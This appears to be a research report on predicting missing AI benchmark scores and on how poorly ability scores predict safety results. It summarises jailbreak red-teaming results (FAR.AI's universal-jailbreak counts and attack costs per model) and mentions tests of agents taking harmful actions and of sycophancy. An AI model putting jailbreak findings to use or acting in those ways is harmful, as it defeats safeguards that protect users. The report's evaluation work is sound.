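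The logits for test B average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.41. Converting the standardised prediction back to a logit gives −0.08 × 0.41 + 0, or about −0.03. Reversing the logit transform gives an estimate for test B of 100/(1 + e^0.03), or about 49.

On the original scale, Aspen's test A score is halfway between Maple's and Oak's, and the midpoint of their test B scores is 50. The estimate is slightly below 50 because the logit transform stretches the gap between 70 and 80 more than the gap between 60 and 70.

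In a full matrix, the correction could change this estimate. If Aspen's two numbers were 0.2 and −0.6, and test B's were 0.5 and 1.0, the correction would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.5. The predicted standardised score would fall to −0.58, and the estimate for test B would be about 44 instead of 49.

### How accurate the estimates are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of a model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the matrix. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for guessing the benchmark's average each time after the same transform. Some regression methods were about as accurate, but they left at least 14% of the hidden scores without a prediction.

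The estimates ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly on a benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. The share rose to 92.1% for pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. In some of these pairs, only one score was an estimate and the other was real. Identifying the top models was harder, and on a typical benchmark the predicted top 10% included 72.4% of the true top 10%.

A new model's scores are harder to predict because the matrix contains no results from it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this case on 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they revealed a few scores at random and predicted the others using only those and the scores of models released earlier. The table shows the error for the median model and the range across all 27.

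| Known scores for the new model | Median error in points | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.3 to 14.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.9 to 7.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5 to 5.7 |

The median error improves between five revealed scores and ten partly because the revealed scores are included as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores, so revealing ten of them adds ten zeros. The median of 21 values is the 11th smallest, so the model's reported median error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of the 11 real errors, not a typical one.

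These 27 models have a median of 34 scores each. If ten of a model's 34 scores are revealed, only about 30% of the real predictions would have errors below the reported median. If five are revealed, about 43% would, so the reported 4.8 points is also a little too low. If one is revealed, the effect is negligible.

The same counting also lowers the 3.9-point error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for predicting all the other benchmarks from five: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and a rating from the programming site Codeforces. They picked these five because the set worked best on this matrix, and they warn that the result doesn't estimate how well it would work on another one. A set restricted to cheap benchmarks gave an error of 4.5 points.

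BenchPress also works on other collections of scores. Its median error was 4.4 points on an August 2026 update of the matrix, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks. Its error was 2.9 points both on a matrix built from HELM's leaderboards and on one built from Every Eval Ever, a shared archive of test results. Using each benchmark's median as the prediction gave an error of 4.1 points on the HELM matrix and 7.0 on the Every Eval Ever matrix. BenchPress's smaller advantage on HELM's scores shows that a low error can partly reflect how similar the models' scores are.

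All these tests check predictions by hiding published scores, so more data of the same kind would not show how accurate the predictions are for scores that are actually missing. Those scores may differ from the published ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and popular benchmarks are over-represented in the matrix, contrary to a standard assumption of matrix completion. If the missing scores include weak results that developers withheld, prediction errors will tend to be larger for them than for published scores. The typical error of 4.6 points therefore applies to scores that someone chose to publish.

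### What makes a prediction less accurate

Prediction error varied about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible causes, some by checking whether they correlated with larger errors and others by removing part of the data and measuring whether the error changed.

A benchmark's scores were harder to predict when they varied widely across models, because a wide spread leaves more room for error. They were also harder to predict when few of the benchmark's scores were known, or when no other benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it.

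The related benchmark doesn't have to cover the same subject. Removing every other benchmark in the same category had no detectable effect on the predictions. But some correlations are probably accidents of small samples. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web research, but only five models had scores on both, all of them near the frontier.

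Prediction errors were larger for weaker models, models that don't write out their reasoning, models with few known scores, and models with no close match in the matrix. Predictions for the newest third of the models were also worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third.

Removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so predictions seem to benefit from models with similar results rather than models from the same developer. The evidence on model size was inconclusive, partly because developers had disclosed the sizes of only 25 models.

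### Estimating the reliability of each prediction

Some predictions are much more accurate than others, so BenchPress also estimates how far off each one is likely to be, using a small neural network trained on past errors. The network receives two kinds of information about an empty cell.

The network's first kind of input is how much other prediction methods disagree about the score. BenchPress runs two variants of its own formula and 12 alternative methods, and a wide spread of answers suggests a larger error. The second kind is how much evidence the matrix contains, including how many scores are known for the model and for the benchmark, and how strong their closest matches are. The network never receives the hidden score.

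Predictions with lower *risk scores* tended to be more accurate. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk, 3.1 for the lowest 60%, and 4.6 for all predictions. An evaluator could therefore use the low-risk estimates for rough planning and spend the testing budget on the others.

BenchPress also uses the risk score to put a range around each prediction. For predictions whose true scores are known, it divides the error by the risk score and finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. It then multiplies the new prediction's risk score by that value to get the range. If the value were 3, a prediction with a risk score of 2 would have a range of plus or minus 6 points, and one with a risk score of 6 would have a range of plus or minus 18. This is a form of *conformal prediction*.

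Zeng and Papailiopoulos report ranges 27.0 points wide for 90% coverage and 19.6 points wide for 80%. With a 27-point range, an estimate of 70 could mean a score from about 56 to 84. The median error of 4.6 points makes the predictions look much more accurate, because it doesn't show how large the errors are in the worse half.

More results on a benchmark narrow the range. In a separate test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the median width of the range for 80% coverage was 32.3 points with five known scores, 25.3 with ten and 23.0 with 20, so most of the improvement came from the first five extra scores.

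### Asking a language model for the score

A language model can also predict a missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 some of a model's known scores and results from the five models whose scores correlated most closely with them, then asked it to predict a hidden score. Its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's 4.6. When they replaced the model and benchmark names with neutral labels, its median error rose to 4.7.

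The names may have helped GPT-5.5 because its training data included information about the models' reputations or the hidden scores themselves. GPT-5.5 couldn't recall a score for a test that nobody has run, so the result without names is a better guide to how well the method would work in that case. Without names, the method did no better than BenchPress. It is also more expensive because each missing score requires a paid model query.

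*Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict scores from written descriptions alone, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. This could be useful for a new benchmark that no model has taken, where BenchPress has no known scores to work from. But a description can't reveal an unexpected result the way real scores can.

### Using saved responses

Two models can get the same score while giving very different answers, and a score matrix doesn't record that difference. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts missing scores from the responses models gave in earlier tests.

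The method converts each question and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar two models' responses are, giving more weight to pairs of responses to similar questions, so the models don't need to have answered the same questions. It uses these similarities to place every model on a kind of map, where models that respond alike are close together. To predict a model's score on a test, the method uses the scores of the five nearest models that have taken it.

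Helm and colleagues compared this with BenchPress-style matrix completion on two collections, one from HELM and one from Every Eval Ever. They knew all the true scores and hid some of them. The table gives the mean absolute error, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Collection | Models | Results available | Matrix completion | Saved responses | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 93 | Half | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
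| HELM | 10 | Half | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 10 | One fifth | 20.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | Half | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | Half | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | One fifth | 14.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Saved responses helped most when there were few models or few results. With all 93 models in the HELM collection, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

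These errors can't be compared directly with BenchPress's 4.6 points because they are means, which a few large misses can raise, and the 4.6 is a median. Helm and colleagues also removed all other models from the same developer before each prediction and used only half of the model's responses on each known test.

The method is also limited in practice because most large leaderboards publish scores but not the responses behind them. Helm and colleagues also assume that a response always gets the same score, which may not be true when a language model is the judge. They hid scores at random, although they note that real gaps depend on a model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do. Their results therefore don't show how the method performs when the missing scores are the weak ones.

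### A pretrained completion model

BenchPress has to fit its formula to each new matrix. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a neural network trained to fill in any matrix without further fitting. Its training data consisted of more than a million artificial matrices with different structures and patterns of missing cells. In some of them, whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, as it would if developers withheld weak results.

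MatrixFormer compares each cell with the others in its row and column, and repeats this through eight layers. For each missing cell, it assigns a probability to every possible range of values, and its estimate is the average value weighted by those probabilities. In principle the probabilities also show how uncertain the estimate is, but Saha and colleagues leave testing the probabilities to future work.

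Saha and colleagues compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge, an established regression method, on four sets of language-model benchmark scores. With 15 selected scores, MatrixFormer explained more of the variation between models than kernel ridge did on two of the sets, including an early version of the BenchPress data, and less on the other two. These results give an evaluator with a working regression method little reason to switch, though MatrixFormer is convenient for someone starting out because it needs no fitting.

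### Running part of the test

The cost of running a benchmark depends largely on its number of items, so an evaluator can save money by testing the model on only some of them. The evaluator then estimates the full score from the model's responses to those items, which can reveal a weakness that its other results don't reflect.

The simplest way to estimate a missing score is to test the model on a random sample of the benchmark's items and report its average. If a model would score 70% on the full benchmark, a random sample of 50 items has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so roughly two thirds of such samples would give a score between 63.5% and 76.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

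Several methods are designed to predict scores more accurately by using older models' results on the full test. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method had to estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark after running it on at most 50 items.

When the new models were similar to the older ones, every method beat the plain average of a random sample on more than half of the benchmarks. One of the best and simplest methods picked 50 items at random and used the older models to learn how results on those items related to the full score. If the 50 items happened to be easy, the older models would score unusually high on them, and the method could correct for that. It reduced the average error by 37% compared with the plain average. Choosing the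 items carefully, as many of the other methods do, seems to matter less than making this correction.

Zhang and colleagues then had the methods learn from weaker models and predict scores for the strongest, as they would have to when a developer releases a more capable model. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. In an image recognition example, the method that had worked well learned only from models with less than 80% accuracy. It still gave good estimates for models in that range, but was much less accurate for better ones.

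One likely reason is that some items are too hard for any of the weaker models to solve, so those models' results can't show how success on these items relates to the full score. A stronger model may solve many of them, and the method then has no basis for deciding how much credit to give it.

An exception was *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), a method Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. In outline, it predicts the result for every item, then corrects the predictions using the real results from the sampled items. Suppose it predicts an average of 70% on the full test and 72% on the 50 sampled items, but the model actually scores 60% on those 50. The predictions for the sample were 12 points too high, so the method lowers its full-test estimate by 12 points, to 58%. AIPW consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but its advantage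 was modest and shrank as the new models pulled further ahead.

The saved-response method can also use a partial run. With only one response from each test in the HELM collection, Helm and colleagues' predictions had a mean error of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 when the score on that single item was used as the estimate. With eight responses, the plain average of their scores had a smaller error than the prediction (9.2 points against 10.9), and combining the two reduced the error to 7.3. Predictions from other models are therefore most useful when the evaluator can run very few items.

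BenchPress may also fail on stronger models, although the evidence is less direct. When it was trained only on older models and tested on 27 new ones, its errors with five known scores were moderate, but most of the new models had fairly recent predecessors in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model without a close match. For a model clearly stronger than any in the matrix, they recommend *observational scaling laws*, a method by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto designed to predict strong models' scores from those of weaker ones. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's sparse matrix, however, that method's median error was 5.9 points at best.

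If a model is well ahead of its predecessors, testing it on a random sample of items is a safer way to estimate its score than predicting from older models alone. The error of this estimate depends mainly on the number of items, and Zhang and colleagues found that random sampling was no less accurate for models unlike those already tested.

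## How well prediction works for safety scores

Nearly all the evidence that missing scores are predictable comes from tests of ability, where strong models tend to do well on everything. Strong models also tend to do well on some safety tests, but resistance to determined attackers seems to depend more on the protections a developer has built than on the model's ability.

### The safety column in BenchPress

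Only one of the 133 benchmarks in BenchPress's matrix, "Safety (OLMES suite)", has safety in its name. It gives one score for a suite of tests. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that best predicts it. The median correlation between a benchmark and its best predictor is 0.97. The safety benchmark's best predictor is HumanEval, a programming test, with a correlation of 0.62, the lowest of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to check.

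Predicting the safety score from HumanEval alone gives a median error of 5.8 points. BenchPress might do better, because it uses all of a model's known scores. But the 5.8-point figure is probably too low, since the formula seems to have been fitted to the same scores it then predicted. It may also be based on very few models, because a benchmark needs scores from only 8 of the 84 models to enter the matrix, and a pair of benchmarks needs only five models in common.

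The safety column is also among the five with the weakest link to general ability, though the link is still positive. This link was measured on the completed matrix, where more than three quarters of the scores are BenchPress's own estimates, and the formula builds in a positive link unless the known scores contradict it. Each estimate starts from the model's average standardised score, so a model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average overall also starts 1.5 above average on safety. If safety on that test is unrelated to ability, the estimate should start at 0, and the two-factor correction has to remove the whole 1.5. With enough safety scores it can do this, but when there are few, the penalty on large corrections limits it. BenchPress may therefore overestimate capable models on a safety test that few models have taken.

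In the check on HELM data, the median error was 2.9 points across a matrix of 83 models and 207 benchmarks. There is no separate figure for safety, so the check doesn't show how accurately safety scores can be predicted.

A small median error in predicting safety test scores can mean little, because many models get nearly the same score. For eight models in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the attack success rate on direct requests ranges from 0% to 4.3%. Guessing 0.7% for every model would be within one percentage point for six of the eight. The rates differ far more when the same benchmark adds attacks, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reaching 45.3%.

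### Which safety tests track ability

Ren and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) reduced each model's results on ability benchmarks to a single score and compared it with the model's safety results. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, so ability scores can predict missing results on those benchmarks reasonably well. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

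Three later studies help show which kinds of test have predictable scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 ability and 39 safety benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares agents' readiness to take harmful actions with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies.

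| What the test measures | Link with ability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness; resistance to fixed hostile inputs | Strong | *Safetywashing* |
| Accuracy on BBQ's questions about stereotypes | Closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests | Desai and colleagues |
| Telling unsafe agent behaviour from safe | 0.71 with MMLU, 20 models | Wang and colleagues |
| Not raising false alarms about safe behaviour | 0.16 with MMLU, 20 models | Wang and colleagues |
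| Not completing harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.12 with GPQA, 18 models | Calculated from Wang and colleagues |
| Not choosing harmful actions as an agent | 0.10 with LMArena rating | *PropensityBench* |
| Resistance to attacks that adapt to the model | Weak | *Safetywashing* |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); weaponisation risk | Negative | *Safetywashing* |

MMLU and GPQA are tests of knowledge. A strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a strong positive one, so scores are hard to predict when the correlation is near zero.

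Scores on tests that a model can fail through poor reasoning tend to correlate with ability. Desai and colleagues give an example from BBQ in which the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that misreads the text. BBQ is one of the five tests in HELM Safety, so part of the HELM average is predictable from ability, for a reason that has little to do with safety.

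Scores on tests of what a model is willing to do track ability less closely. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both score 33% on GPQA, but on AgentHarm, where 1 is safest, they score 0.81 and 0.24. AgentHarm scores also depend on skill, because the safety score is 1 minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completes, and a refusal earns no separate credit. An agent that tries to do harm and fails can therefore get a high safety score. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models.

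Models from the same company can also differ much more in capability than in safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights scenarios, rates Claude Opus 4.8 above Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.71 points on capability but below it by 0.09 points on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

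A model's score on a safety test can be predicted better from another safety test than from an ability test, if both safety tests measure the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of harmful requests under three attack templates, after controlling for the models' MMLU and GPQA scores. The correlation is based on only 19 models, so its plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

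In Desai and colleagues' results, correlations between refusal benchmarks were often near or below zero, and the same was true among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content. Scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than topic was. Free-text tests judged by a language model tended to agree with one another whatever they were meant to measure. Models with high refusal scores also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. An estimator that treats every safety score as evidence of one general "safety" would therefore push some of its estimates in the wrong direction.

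Small samples make all these links harder to learn. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.64 with avoiding false alarms, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A formula fitted to eight models' safety scores could easily pick up a chance correlation like this and apply it to the ninth.

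### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

The largest measured differences between leading models come from FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they broke publicly known attacks into 67 components, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. In the week of 13 July they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together, using the same harmful requests for every model. The requests covered five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), and a universal jailbreak had to pass the 75% threshold in at least one area.

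| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The lowest and highest costs differ by a factor of at least 240. The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated, but Timm and colleagues report that the models kept the same order under the alternatives they tried. For each of Grok and Gemini, random and expert attacks also revealed the same weak areas. Across the ten combinations of model and area, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

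A random sample of 1,000 attempts can miss attacks that work. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, the sample would miss them all about 5% of the time. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The results therefore show that two models were easy to defeat, but they are weaker evidence of how secure the other two are. FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them and to revise the test, so later costs may not be comparable with July's.

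### Whether ability scores could have predicted the spread

Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier models, and two of their models appear in BenchPress's matrix, which allows a rough check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the five strongest of their 84 models on general ability. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either kind of search, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 18 with one and 231 with the other. An estimate based on general ability would have given the two models similar scores and missed the large difference that the test found.

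BenchPress's second factor separates kinds of ability test, and nothing about that division suggests a link with safeguards. With only four models, someone who has seen the results could always find a pattern in the ability scores that fits them. A random ability ranking has a one in six chance of placing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above the other two.

This result is compatible with *Safetywashing*, which found that resistance to fixed hostile inputs correlates with ability. A correlation that is strong across a wide range of models can disappear among the few best, because their abilities are so similar that other differences matter more.

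The most likely difference here is the protection around the model. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, including filters on requests and replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning. A mathematics test doesn't show whether a company has built these defences.

A model's developer might predict its resistance to attack better than its ability does. Two versions each from Anthropic and OpenAI had no universal jailbreaks, while both versions of Grok had some. BenchPress's ability estimates barely changed when the data excluded other models from the same developer, but that may not be true of estimates of attack resistance. Seven models from four companies are too few to build an estimator on, and a company's record can't reveal a mistake in its newest model.

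### Why similar models cannot reveal an unusual failure

Suppose ten earlier models all score about 80 on ability tests and have ASRs between 3% and 7%. Two new models, Willow and Yew, also score 80. Willow's true ASR is 5%, but Yew's is 60% because a mistake late in training weakened its refusals without affecting its other abilities.

Willow and Yew have the same ability scores, so an estimator that uses only those scores must give them the same estimate. Based on the earlier models, that estimate would be about 5%, which is right for Willow but 55 points too low for Yew. A better formula wouldn't help, because the true rates are 55 points apart and any single estimate must be off by at least 27.5 points for one of the models.

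Neither the uncertainty range nor the average error would reveal the failure. Since the estimator missed the earlier models by at most 2 points, it might put a range of 3% to 7% around Yew's estimate. A 90% range only has to contain the true value for nine in ten models, and Yew can be one of the exceptions. If an estimator misses 99 models by 1 point and Yew by 55, its median error is 1 point and its mean error is about 1.5.

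Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench. An estimate from its other four HELM Safety scores would have been about 0.95, or 55 points too high on a 100-point scale. More safety results improve an estimate only if at least one of them is sensitive to the same weakness as the missing test.

Briefly testing the model itself can reveal errors that data from similar models can't. If an evaluator sends Yew ten random requests from the benchmark, there is a 99% chance that at least three succeed. If Yew's true rate were 5%, that chance would be about 1%. Ten requests would therefore be enough to show that the 5% estimate was badly wrong for Yew.

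Narrow weaknesses are harder to catch. If Yew failed on only 8 of a benchmark's 400 requests, all about one subject, a random sample of ten requests would include any of those eight less than a fifth of the time. The overall ASR would also look harmless, at 2%. An evaluator worried about a particular subject needs to test it directly.

### How changes to safeguards make an estimate out of date

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its ability scores. Suppose a model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, and the developer adds a filter that stops four out of five successful attacks. The ASR falls to 6%. If the filter doesn't affect ordinary questions, the model's mathematics and coding scores stay the same, and so does any safety estimate based on them.

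A new version of a model can also differ in safety from the old one even when their ability scores are similar. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B score 47% and 50% on GPQA, but Wang and colleagues measured AgentHarm safety scores of 0.78 for the older model and 0.39 for the newer one. An estimate that reused the older model's score would have been twice the newer model's measured score.

A model update can improve protection in one area without improving it in others. Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 in biology and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more against Grok 4.5 overall. Adjusting Grok 4.3's scores in every area to reflect the progress in biology would therefore have overestimated Grok 4.5's protection in the other four.

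Attack success rates (ASRs) also go out of date. Developers often block the exact wording of a published attack once it has spread, so Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them. An old ASR for a published prompt may therefore be too high for that prompt today and too low for a new variation on it.

Measured scores go out of date for the same reasons, but each one applies to a particular model version and test date. A matrix estimate combines results from many models tested at different times, so recalculating it today doesn't make it current if the safety scores behind it are a year old.

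### A direct test that HELM's data would allow

None of these studies reports a test in which measured ASRs specifically were hidden and then predicted. HELM Safety's released data would make such a test possible, because Stanford AIMS hosts the individual results of all 81 models on the Anthropic Red Team prompts and on the HarmBench requests from Mazeika and colleagues.

The HarmBench page already includes a related analysis. It uses a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each model a safety level θ and each request a difficulty z. The probability that a reply is safe is

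p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − z))).

The formula was fitted to 80% of the 32,400 results and tested on the other 20%. Given one safe and one unsafe reply from that 20%, it assigned the safe one a higher probability 92.4% of the time. This is a good result, but a typical model had about 320 of its 400 results in the fitting data, which is enough to calculate its score quite accurately. For an untested model, the estimator would have to find θ without any such results.

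A researcher could make the test harder by hiding every HarmBench result for one model, estimating its attack success rate, and repeating this for all 81 models. HELM gives some responses half marks, so the researcher would first have to decide which ratings count as a successful attack.

Researchers should estimate safety scores from ability scores alone, from other safety scores alone, and from both together. Comparing the accuracy of these estimates would show how much ability scores contribute. A stricter test would also exclude all models from the same developer as the one being estimated and all models released after it, which is closer to the situation when a new model appears.

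If developers tend to withhold bad results, hiding models at random would still make the task too easy. The researcher could imitate selective publication by removing most of the high attack success rates (ASRs) before fitting the formula, then checking the estimates for the removed models. If those estimates were far too low, an evaluator would know not to rely on the method for developers that publish selectively.

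The median error should be reported alongside the errors for the ten least safe models, the largest single error and the share of errors above 20 points. These would show more about whether the method identifies dangerous models. Stanford AIMS marks both sets of results as saturated, which usually means that many models score near the top, so guessing a typical score for every model may already give a small median error.

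The fairest comparison for an estimator is a small real test. For a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, a random sample of 30 HarmBench requests would have a median error of about 5 points. BenchPress's typical error is similar, at 4.6 points, but on a matrix made up mostly of ability tests. An estimator that was not clearly more accurate on safety scores than a 30-request test would be worth using only for models that only their developers can run.

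A good result would apply only to direct requests like those HELM sends. FAR.AI saw its spread between models when they were under attack, and testing predictions of that spread would require running the same attacks on dozens of models instead of four.

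## How far developers' own results and outside evaluations agree

Leaderboards and prediction tools such as BenchPress rely on many scores that developers report. If these scores usually matched those of outside evaluators, it would matter little who ran a test. The two match closely on one well-known test of knowledge. Safety scores are harder to check because developers and outside evaluators seldom report results for the same test on the same model.

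### Epoch AI's check on GPQA

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that tests knowledge and reasoning rather than safety. The comparison covers eight models, the best from each developer among those Epoch AI had tested.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Standard error | z |
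|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

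The last column gives the z-score, which is the gap divided by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For GPT-5, this is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least that large would arise about 59% of the time. A gap usually counts as significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight gaps is close to either threshold. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer.

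The developer's figure was higher than Epoch AI's for six models and lower for two. One of the lower figures, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed, so it isn't really a self-reported score. Without it, six of seven developer figures are higher, and the seven average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. If high and low were equally likely, at least six of seven would be high about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high, by too little to matter for most purposes.

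The z-test could easily miss a moderate exaggeration, because a gap had to reach about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.1 to count as significant. The standard errors behind these thresholds may also be too large for this comparison. Choosing GPQA Diamond's 198 questions at random would by itself cause an error of 2 to 3 points. But both sides used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both scores and can't explain a gap between them. On the other hand, the test assumes the developer's score is exact, which makes gaps look more significant than they are.

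Close agreement between developers' and outsiders' GPQA results is weak evidence that their safety scores also agree. GPQA is multiple-choice, so answers are scored against a key rather than by a judge. Most safety scores depend on a judge, the system prompt and any filters, which leaves much more room for a developer and an outsider to disagree.

### How often both sides report the same test

Most scores have no second result to check them against. In the collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, which covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. By contrast, none of Epoch AI's eight gaps on GPQA reached 5 points. This suggests that GPQA is unusually easy to reproduce, at least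 for well-known models. The 51.9% figure doesn't show whether developers' scores tend to be higher, and some of the disagreements may be between two outside evaluators.

Readers can rarely find out why two scores differ. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers' records in the collection contained none of the settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents outside the collection.

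Developers' release reports often compare models without testing them all the same way. Türkoğlu randomly sampled 40 of 64 reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) linked from the software library Hugging Face Transformers. He found that 22 copied comparison scores, 8 reran every compared model under one set-up, and 8 included a third-party evaluation. Only the report on Mistral 7B both reran every model and included a third-party evaluation, which was a human evaluation.

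According to Türkoğlu's report-by-report data, 19 of the 22 reports that copied scores had also rerun some of the comparison models. Their tables therefore probably mix new and copied scores, and readers need to know which are which. He accepts that copying is sometimes unavoidable because a developer may be unable to run a rival's model.

These counts cover reports from 2020 to 2026 and are not specific to safety. Language models did the coding. A program checked that every quotation was genuine, but no person has yet checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The sample also leaves out 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper. Türkoğlu considers these the least documented, so the actual situation may be worse than the counts suggest.

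*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) scores ten models, four controlled by their providers and six open-weight, on seven safety indicators, including resistance to attack, privacy and transparency. The evidence comes from developers' reports, independent benchmarks and company disclosures, and 13 of the 70 scores are estimates. Scores for resistance to repeated attacks range from 0.15 to 0.52, where higher is safer, but some of that range could come from differences between the tests. The paper warns that putting the scores on one scale does not make the tests equivalent, and it puts little emphasis on its own ranking.

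### Which harms each side covers

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely by third parties, 17 were entirely by developers, and 20 contained results from both. The team rated how much detail each source gave on seven kinds of social impact. A source got 0 for reporting nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Ratings for environmental and financial costs used slightly different criteria.

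Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The table shows what developers and third parties each focused on. The last column counts third-party results, so one source that covers ten models adds ten to the count.

| Impact | Release reports that mention it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
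| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

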